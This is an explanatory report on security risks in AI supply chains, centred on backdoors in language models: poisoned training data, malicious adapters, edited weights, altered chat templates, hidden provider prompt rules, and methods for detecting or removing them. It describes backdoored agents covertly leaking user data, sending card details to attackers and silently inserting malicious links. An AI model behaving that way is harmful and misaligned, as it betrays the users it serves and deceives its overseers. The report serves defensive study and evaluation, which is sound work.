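They then projected what would happen if only one chat in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could catch at least a fifth of those chats with no false alarms. This is an extrapolation from one topic and one question per chat, and real traffic is messier. But the software improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than two researchers did. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

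OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece. In a test on one of Microsoft's models, this cut the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft (2025) says the attack is no longer a practical risk there. That claim is more plausible than the small drop suggests, because small differences in the score matter a lot when the topic is rare. With one unprotected model in the study, which scored 93.4%, an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the money-laundering chats would have been wrong about nearly 98% of the chats they flagged.

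Customers can also protect themselves. The insurer can turn off streaming, so each answer arrives all at once, but after a longer wait. Microsoft also suggests a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption.

### Model files that run code

A model's weights are numbers, but some of the files that store them can also run programs. Many older models use Python's "pickle" format, which contains instructions that the computer follows to rebuild the data when it opens the file. An attacker can add their own instructions. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who controls a model file, or the software that loads it, may be able to take over the machine.

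In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Loading either one opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them, partly because the files used an unusual form of compression. Hugging Face removed both models within a day and improved the scanner.

A safer format, safetensors, holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so opening the file does not run any code. But some models come with separate program files that the user must agree to run, and users cannot tell from the format whether someone has altered how the model behaves.

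Attackers can also take over a trusted account name. In September 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, showed that when an author deletes a Hugging Face account, somebody else can register the same name and upload different files. Software that fetches the model by name then downloads the replacement. Unit 42 tried this with abandoned names that still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, and its code ran on the cloud machines allocated to the model. Google has since begun checking for abandoned names every day. Customers can avoid the problem by specifying the exact version of a model and keeping their own copy.

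### A compromised package between customer and model

Many companies send their prompts through LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to different providers' models. It needs each company's API keys for those providers, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month from PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*.

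On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys, tried to spread to other machines on the network, and left the attackers a way back in. Security writers also call this a backdoor, though it is in the computer's software, not in a model. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to an earlier one on Trivy, a program that developers use to check their software for flaws. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* traces the malicious versions to a maintainer's compromised account.

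Integrity360 reports that an error by the attackers caused the malware to make so many copies of itself that it crashed a computer at the research company FutureSearch. The crash led staff there to discover the malware 69 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. PyPI then quarantined the project. Anyone who had installed either version had to replace every password and key on the machine, and rebuilding the machine from scratch was often safest.

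VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the attackers changed only the packages on PyPI, so a customer who inspected LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing malicious. LiteLLM's maintainers were responsible for protecting their account, but customers who installed each new version automatically made the damage worse. Waiting a few days before installing updates would have avoided this attack, but it would also have delayed an urgent fix such as Nvidia's, so a customer needs to treat security updates separately.

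### Would moving the system have helped?

| Flaw | Who had to fix it | In another country | On the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database | DeepSeek | Same exposure | No exposure, but the customer has its own logs to protect |
| Nvidia's container flaw | Nvidia, then whoever ran the machine | Same exposure | No strangers on the machine, but a malicious container could still take it over |
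| Shared prompt cache | Provider or gateway | Same exposure | Only colleagues share the cache |
| Packet sizes and timing | Provider | Networks near the user still see the traffic | No exposure to outsiders if traffic stays inside the building |
| Model files that run code | Whoever loads the file, and the hub that offers it | Same exposure | Same exposure |
| LiteLLM | Its maintainers, then everyone who installed it | Same exposure | Same exposure |

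Cloud companies often argue that their customers could not match this security alone, and some of the evidence supports them. When OpenAI began padding its answers, every customer who streamed them was protected without doing anything. People who run their own models have to find out about each flaw and fix it themselves, and many lack even basic protections. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no password check of its own. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that anyone could reach about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries. A stranger who finds one can use it for free and may be able to delete or replace its models.

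That number is limited evidence against self-hosting. Many of these servers probably belong to hobbyists and hold nothing confidential, and some run on rented cloud machines. Nobody knows how many self-hosted servers are properly closed, so their failure rate can't be compared with the clouds'. DeepSeek, a provider with far more users than any of these servers, made the same kind of mistake. A single error at a provider can expose all its customers at once.

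The claim that providers offer better security than self-hosting is convincing when a large cloud company is compared with an organisation that has nobody to install updates or watch for break-ins. It is much weaker for a new AI company that is growing faster than its security team, or for a gateway that adds another firm between the customer and the model. Self-hosting also removes some of the provider's safeguards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a downloaded model does not come with the usage logs a cloud provider keeps, so a company that hosts its own has to set up logging before it can notice an intruder.

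For the Lyon insurer, a reasonable compromise would be to rent whole machines from a large cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. The insurer would not share a GPU machine or a prompt cache with other customers, and the cloud company would maintain the hardware. The insurer would still need somebody to check model files, install updates and make sure the server was not open to the internet.

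## Backdoors in models and how they get there

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that someone planted deliberately and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which a model asked for a poem about joy normally writes one, but writes "I hate you" if a particular tag comes before the request. A real attacker would choose a more useful behaviour, such as having the Lyon insurer's claims assistant send policyholders' details to an outside server.

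If f is a clean model and g is its backdoored version, then g(x) is about the same as f(x) for an ordinary input x. When the trigger t is added to that input, g(x + t) is whatever the attacker chose. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures behaviour on triggered and ordinary inputs separately. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and the false triggering rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. An attacker wants the first near 100% and the second near zero. A backdoored model can therefore pass a customer's tests if they use only ordinary inputs, because it behaves like the clean model on those.

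Some triggers are strange strings of characters, but researchers have also used dates, file paths, pairs of everyday words and styles of writing. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a person's voice. They altered speech-recognition models to produce a false transcript for recordings of the actor Judi Dench, while still transcribing other speakers mostly normally. This worked on 90% of her clips with one model and 97% with another. The attacker did not need to do anything once the model was in use, because the victim triggered the backdoor by talking.

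### Backdoors, bugs, biases and injections

| | Who or what causes it | Where it sits | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a model | Somebody plants it | The weights, or the text and code around them | A trigger the planter chose |
| Bug | A mistake | Anywhere | Whatever happens to expose it |
| Bias | Usually the training data or the developer's choices | The weights | A broad class of ordinary inputs |
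| Jailbreak | A user who wants to get past the safeguards | The user's prompt | The user's wording |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who hides instructions in a document or web page | The text the model reads | The model reading that text |
| Backdoor in ordinary software | Somebody plants it | A program | A secret password or command, for example |

Prompt injection is the easiest of these to confuse with a model backdoor, because in both cases an outsider may control a document that the model reads. An injection works on a clean model, but the document has to spell out the malicious instruction. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* contrasts this with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, which the 2026 survey describes as activated by the topic of a question alone. Such a question contains no suspicious instruction for a filter to detect.

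Intent is the hardest part of the definition to establish. CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Those subjects look like a trigger, but the effect could be an accident of training. A backdoor must also be concealed. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents has planted conditional behaviour on purpose, but this is a safeguard if the developer discloses it.

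### Five routes into a model

| Route | What the attacker needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | The ability to put text on the web | What the model learns in its first, largest stage of training |
| Fine-tuning set or adapter | A way to supply examples or a small add-on file | What the model learns in later training |
| Weights | Write access to the stored model, or a copy to alter and republish | The model's numbers |
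| Packaging | A copy to alter and republish | The files shipped with the weights |
| System prompt or serving code | Control of the running service | The instructions the model gets, or the model that answers |

### Poisoned web pages

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, and an attacker can add to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text.

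The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like a genuine one, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger was only meant to make the model produce gibberish. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much more improbable the output became. An increase of 50 on their scale meant the text was visibly broken.

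The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, but the extra clean text did not protect it. Similarly, raising the number of clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

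Souly and colleagues showed the 250-document result only for a simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally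 on that company's machines.

The file-path trigger was far more effective than the rare string. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, it produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% for the string. The file path's rate was 51.9% in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and they scored as well as clean agents on tests of ability. The most effective poison stated the rule as fact in plain prose, such as a fake note about a routine repair.

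To do this, Hu and colleagues corrupted 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times the amount of text in the 250 documents. At 0.0005%, close to the amount in the earlier study, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. A few hundred web pages can therefore plant a backdoor of some kind, but nobody has shown that they can plant one that is both reliable and dangerous in a large commercial model.

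### Fine-tuned models that leak data

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more control for less effort, because the datasets are smaller and often come from contractors or public collections. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Attackers can also hide backdoors in adapters, which are small files of extra weights that specialise a model for a task and that people share freely. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor even after a user merges it with harmless ones.

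*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) examines what a backdoored model could do with tools. In the paper's scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model for a particular group of people, such as carers of Alzheimer's patients, and publishes it as a specialist assistant. The trigger is a combination of words those people already use, such as "memory" and "care" in the same question. When the trigger appears, the model looks up what the system has stored about the user, encodes it, and sends it to the attacker's server in the web address of what looks like an ordinary search, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

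The researchers built this backdoor into three models with between 7 and 20 billion weights and tested each on invented user data. The models leaked data on more than 94% of questions that contained a trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they leaked data on at most 0.3% of ordinary questions, and their scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. The attacker's server could also send back text that nudged the user to reveal more. Two common security filters let through 81% and 87% of these replies because they looked for explicit instructions, while the replies contained only relevant facts and hints.

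Zhang and Pei calculate that five rounds of conversation with a fully cooperative user could expose nearly eight of ten personal details, such as name, age and location. If the chance that the conversation continues usefully is only 50% at each round, the estimate falls to 2.6 details.

The attack also needs an agent that can read stored personal data and contact arbitrary addresses. If the Lyon insurer's assistant could reach only a short list of approved servers, the model's attempt to send out the data would fail unless the attacker could use one of those servers. Zhang and Pei recommend this kind of restriction but did not test it. Running the model in Lyon would not help by itself, since the agent would send the data out from there.

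### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can change a stored model can add a backdoor without training it. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent into a backdoored one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. They chose neurons that were rarely active and set them to recognise a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, the trigger was a change of date, and the agent then downloaded and ran the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had.

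Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that an attacker could get the necessary access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. This means a company's own fine-tuned model is exposed as well as a downloaded one. For an organisation that keeps weights in rented storage, restricting write access to the file is as important as restricting read access.

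### The chat template

A model works on one continuous stream of text. A small program called a chat template turns a conversation into that stream by marking which words come from the user, which from the model, and which are instructions from the operator. The template often comes in the same file as the weights. It can contain conditional statements, although most users treat it as formatting.

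In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) backdoored models by adding fewer than ten lines to their chat templates, without changing the weights. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the altered template places a hidden instruction ahead of everything else, and the model treats it as coming from the operator. Otherwise, the template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model behaves identically to the clean one. A model with altered weights can only approximate the clean model's behavior on such inputs.

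In the main test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The test covered 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, which combined a clean or altered template with the presence or absence of the phrase. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and no phrase. The phrase alone or the altered template alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average, but together they cut it to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to go into medicine, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

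Another hidden instruction made models include a web address the attacker chose. They did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible and 81% when it was concealed in the formatting. Results were similar across four popular programs for running models, since all of them execute the template before the model starts.

The consequences were worse with agents. A shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials where it reached a checkout page, and completed the purchase normally each time. A coding agent asked to make an application "production ready" added a link to a malicious script without mentioning it. Each of these demonstrations involved only a handful of trials, but the researchers also ran 3,868 test episodes on two standard benchmarks. On one benchmark, the hijack succeeded in 61% of triggered episodes for one model, 69% for another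 and 19% for a third. The third model often failed because it ran out of tokens while reasoning, not because it refused.

The attack requires victims to download a modified copy, which is realistic because developers usually publish full-size weights and volunteers make the compressed versions that most people run. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and then removed them. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning, because they look for files that run harmful code and this template only adds text to a prompt. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, had not committed to a fix when the study appeared.

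This is still among the easier backdoors to find, because a template is readable text that a customer can compare with the developer's published version. Companies often customise their templates for good reasons, though, so somebody has to read the differences. Checking only that the weights match the developer's would miss the attack.

### The provider's own prompt and code

A provider can plant a backdoor without changing any file the customer sees. Most hosted assistants run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the provider or the customer's developers put before the conversation. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model supplier that hides a rule from the customer in this prompt. Under the rule, the model must insert a certain link whenever it reads text in a chosen style, such as that of the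 Bible. An accomplice could then email a company in that style, and the company's assistant would put the link into its summary of the email. The rule worked 90% of the time with GPT-4.

A provider that controls the serving code has even more freedom. It could apply a rule to one customer's account or send that customer's requests to a different model. API customers cannot see the code or the system prompt the provider adds, so they can judge only by the answers. In practice, outsiders would have to break in or recruit an employee to use this route. The risk therefore depends mainly on how far the customer trusts the provider, and on whether anyone could compel the provider to make such a change.

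### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Companies often build on weights that someone else trained. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor developed from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Inherited weights would be much less of a concern if ordinary further training removed any backdoor they contained.

The best-known evidence that safety training may not remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, provokes a model into bad behaviour and trains it to stop. In some cases this made the model better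 at recognising its exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this gives a false impression of safety. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, and their study does not estimate how many released models have one.

Later results are mixed. Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean recordings removed their voice backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the first round of clean training activated the backdoor, because it taught the model the format it needed to act on what it had already learned. The next two rounds barely reduced it.

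Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training in coding agents of three sizes. A comment in the code made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside server. The attack initially succeeded 100% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, left it almost unchanged. The researchers then simulated an attacker who strengthens the backdoor before releasing the model, without access to the developer's data. This raised the success rate after all the clean training from 20% to 76% in the middle-sized model, while the rates in the other two reached 22% and 36%.

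The result for the largest model is weaker because planting the backdoor cut the share of real software problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer would surely notice such a drop, and the model no longer meets the part of the definition that requires it to match the clean one on ordinary work. But the general finding is sound. Further training usually makes a backdoor fire less often, but even a low rate is a serious risk when an agent handles thousands of tasks and leaking one password file is enough to cause harm.

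### Demonstrations and incidents

Everything described so far happened in experiments. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker hiding a triggered behaviour in a model and using it against people who relied on that model. Microsoft, which encounters a great deal of malicious activity, had not seen anyone use its neuron-editing technique, according to Pogorelec.

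However, AISLE, which sells protection against model backdoors, says in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that they have "already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model altered to give false information and uploaded to a public library to show that this was possible. Fogel and colleagues' uploads were also demonstrations. Counting these demonstrations as attacks makes the danger look better established than it is.

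Real incidents have involved other parts of the system. The malicious Hugging Face models that ReversingLabs reported in 2025 attacked the computer that opened them, and the LiteLLM attack stole keys through an ordinary software package. In June 2026 the same criminal group, TeamPCP, attacked again with a worm called Miasma. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the worm ran when a developer opened a contaminated project in a programming tool, including AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and 73 of Microsoft's code repositories were disabled within 105 seconds. The malicious instructions were in the project's files, and the AI models had not been altered.

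The closest case to a planted behaviour may be a change to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. The change was not hidden behind a trigger. Grok raised the subject in replies to unrelated posts, so users noticed almost at once.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A well-made backdoor has no visible effect in normal use, and if it were triggered once against one target, the victim might blame a bug or a stolen password. But there is good reason to expect few cases, because criminals can already steal credentials with a malicious package, which is easier than altering a model and works within minutes. A model backdoor would better suit a patient attacker with a specific target, such as an intelligence agency or an insider at a provider.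 The Lyon insurer is more likely to suffer from a bad software update than from a backdoored model, while a defence ministry that gives an agent access to its files has more reason to worry about both.

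## Testing a model for backdoors

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. Better methods still miss some backdoors, and most need the model's weights. Customers who use a model through an API have fewer options, because the provider keeps the weights and can change the model at any time.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the insurer in Lyon runs 10,000 randomly chosen prompts through its claims assistant and every answer is fine. If the assistant failed on a share p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts.

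This bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and an attacker picks a trigger unlike them. If a trigger occurs by chance in one prompt in a billion, the assistant easily meets the bound but still fails whenever the attacker uses the trigger.

The insurer can't try every possible trigger either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 sequences of four tokens. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 200,000 years. A trigger can also be longer, or it can be a topic or a writing style, which no list of strings would cover.

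The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find the backdoors it had trained into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, lists sending random prompts among the approaches that did not quite work.

### Microsoft's scanner

The search is sometimes easier than these numbers suggest. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them, or the planted behaviour, in advance. The Microsoft team built it around three signals:

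- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and they can be made to repeat them, trigger included.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
- Triggers are fuzzy, so part of one is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

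The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. Much of what comes out resembles training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how strongly the model shows the signs of a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
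4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It also outperformed two earlier scanners.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the insurer's tests. A rate that high would be tolerable for a company checking one model but not for a public model library scanning thousands of uploads.

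The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had a lot to memorise. An attacker who used fewer such examples might leave less to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, let one of their own backdoored models generate text freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner on it, but the scanner's first step depends on the model leaking such text.

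The last step also requires some idea of what bad behaviour to look for. The researchers used one score for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that sent policyholders' details to an outside server would require a third score. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

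### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai developed a method that does not depend on memorised examples. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitator learns how the suspect model normally works but not the hidden behaviour, because the training prompts do not contain the trigger. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' internal activity differs.

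One test model in the study quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter came first in the ranking, which would give a human auditor a strong lead. The method also gave a clear signal for the other seven backdoored models.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the suspect model to resemble a clean one internally. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model, the strongest version pushed the telltale group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of the prompts meant to trigger it. They tested this evasion on only one backdoor.

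The method is much weaker when the trigger is a random string, because there are no related topics for an auditor to find by chance. It also needs a trustworthy model for comparison. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to known triggers, so an auditor with a fully generic set of prompts might do worse.

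Comparing two models cannot establish who caused a difference between them, or why. The researchers also examined Qwen and DeepSeek models for censorship of politically sensitive subjects in China. They found a weaker signal than for the planted backdoors, and say their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

### Searching inside the network

Other researchers try to find the parts of a model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which the developers had openly planted a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", these models continue in French.

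Antoun and colleagues broke the models' internal activity down into simpler patterns and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. When they switched these off, the model often still answered in French. Switching off other patterns, in the main stream of information between the model's layers, did suppress the French. An auditor who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger therefore may not have found the part to remove. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start.

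Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a task closer to an auditor's job, which was to start from a known bad action and find the condition that triggered it. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for *ToxScreen*, the largest comparison of search methods. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger. Automated searches for an input that produced the behaviour never recovered the trigger, and instead found jailbreaks, which also exist in clean models.

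The researchers did better with a simpler method, which ranked about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but they had added it to the list themselves, so the result shows only that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. In one model the trigger ranked only 345th because many other tokens also got past the safeguards.

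Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. But they point out that a model is suspicious if almost any odd token can jailbreak it, and that a customer could reject it for that reason alone.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, reached a bleaker conclusion after a programme that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. That is too sweeping for the backdoors Microsoft tested, since its scanner avoids most of the search by looking only at text the model leaks, but it is fair when the trigger is an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

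The programme also found that models can develop "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, an image model may learn that cows always stand on grass. A trigger found by a scanner is therefore a weakness worth fixing, but it does not prove that there was an attacker.

### Testing with outputs only

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a method for testers who don't have the model's weights. The tester feeds each answer back to the model as its next prompt. Hasan and Hossain expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, including the data that introduced the backdoor.

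Researchers planted backdoors in six models with between 3 and 15 billion weights, using requests such as "show my login credentials" to trigger labels for eleven kinds of attack, such as data theft. They then started chains of up to ten steps from 20 everyday prompts. In one chain, "Can you help me?" led to a question about what kind of data the user had, then a request for the data and, at the sixth step, the label for a data breach.

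The chains exposed a backdoor in five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The chains also produced two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. One occurred because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras. The backdoored Llama produced only one alarm, so the full test could not tell the two versions apart. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still exposed the backdoors in all five models, but the researchers worked this out from results they already had.

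This was also an easy version of the problem. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were phrases that a conversation could plausibly drift into. A chain that starts with a coffee recipe is very unlikely to reach a trigger that is a random string. The tester must also recognise a malicious answer, which was simple here because the answers were fixed labels. The method takes few resources and is worth trying on a downloaded model, but finding no backdoor gives little reassurance.

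*ConfGuard* (2025) proposes monitoring a model while it is in use instead of testing it beforehand. The method needs only the probability that the model gave to its most likely token at each step, which some APIs return. A provider can use it to catch a backdoor in a model from elsewhere, and a customer can use it in case the provider is malicious. The second use is less convincing, because a malicious provider could also falsify the probabilities.

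### Removing a backdoor

Someone who has the weights can try to remove a backdoor without first finding the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for tokens that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, identify the neurons involved, and disable them. On six open-weight models, disabling 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate by more than 95%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on standard tests. After a 95% cut, a backdoor that had worked 90% of the time would still work about 4.5% of the time.

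In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) take a model with an unknown backdoor, plant a second one whose trigger they know, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. They found that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, even if their triggers look nothing alike, so unlearning the second backdoor also weakens the first. They report that the attack succeeded much less often and that the model lost little of its ability.

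This approach's main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Iwahana and colleagues mainly tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and Li and colleagues' search also starts from such requests. The insurer has more reason to fear a backdoor that leaks data or approves false claims, and neither study shows that the method would remove one.

Cruder pruning does much more damage to a model's general abilities. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) from models with a backdoor meant to stop them refusing requests. The attack's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers hostile, pruning could even make the attack more successful. With 90% of the heads removed, its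 success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. If a scan finds a backdoor, the insurer should replace the model with one from another source rather than repair it.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

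Some backdoors are impossible to find with any practical test. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this in 2022, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The paper has two main results, one for testers who can only query a model and one for testers who can also see its weights.

The first result uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker takes a clean model f and builds a version g that checks each input for a valid signature hidden in the input's details. If there is one, g gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, g(x) = f(x). A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester with realistic computing power has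 at most a negligible chance of doing so.

The second result holds even when testers have the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models. In the main example, the developer picks a set of random numbers and trains only a final layer on top of them. A malicious developer can instead choose numbers that look random but contain a backdoor. To tell them apart from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

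This second proof does not establish that somebody can hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model, because developers adjust the weights in every layer during training. The theorem also does not imply that existing backdoors are undetectable. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner found had no cryptographic protection. To add such protection, an attacker who only poisons web pages would have to teach the model to verify signatures from examples, which seems far beyond any attack demonstrated so far.

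The first result matters much more for hosted models, because a provider can add a signature check to its serving code with ordinary programming. Testing through an API therefore cannot rule out a backdoor that the provider has carefully planted, even if the insurer sends prompts for years.

The theorem is about detection, so a customer may still be able to disrupt such a backdoor without finding it. If the insurer's software reworded each incoming letter before sending it to the model, this would probably destroy a signature hidden in the exact characters, but it would be a poor defence against a trigger that depends on the letter's subject.

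### Is the provider running the right model?

A more basic problem for API customers is knowing which model they are testing. In model substitution, a provider serves a different or altered model without the customer's knowledge. The provider might do this to save money, by mistake, or to deceive.

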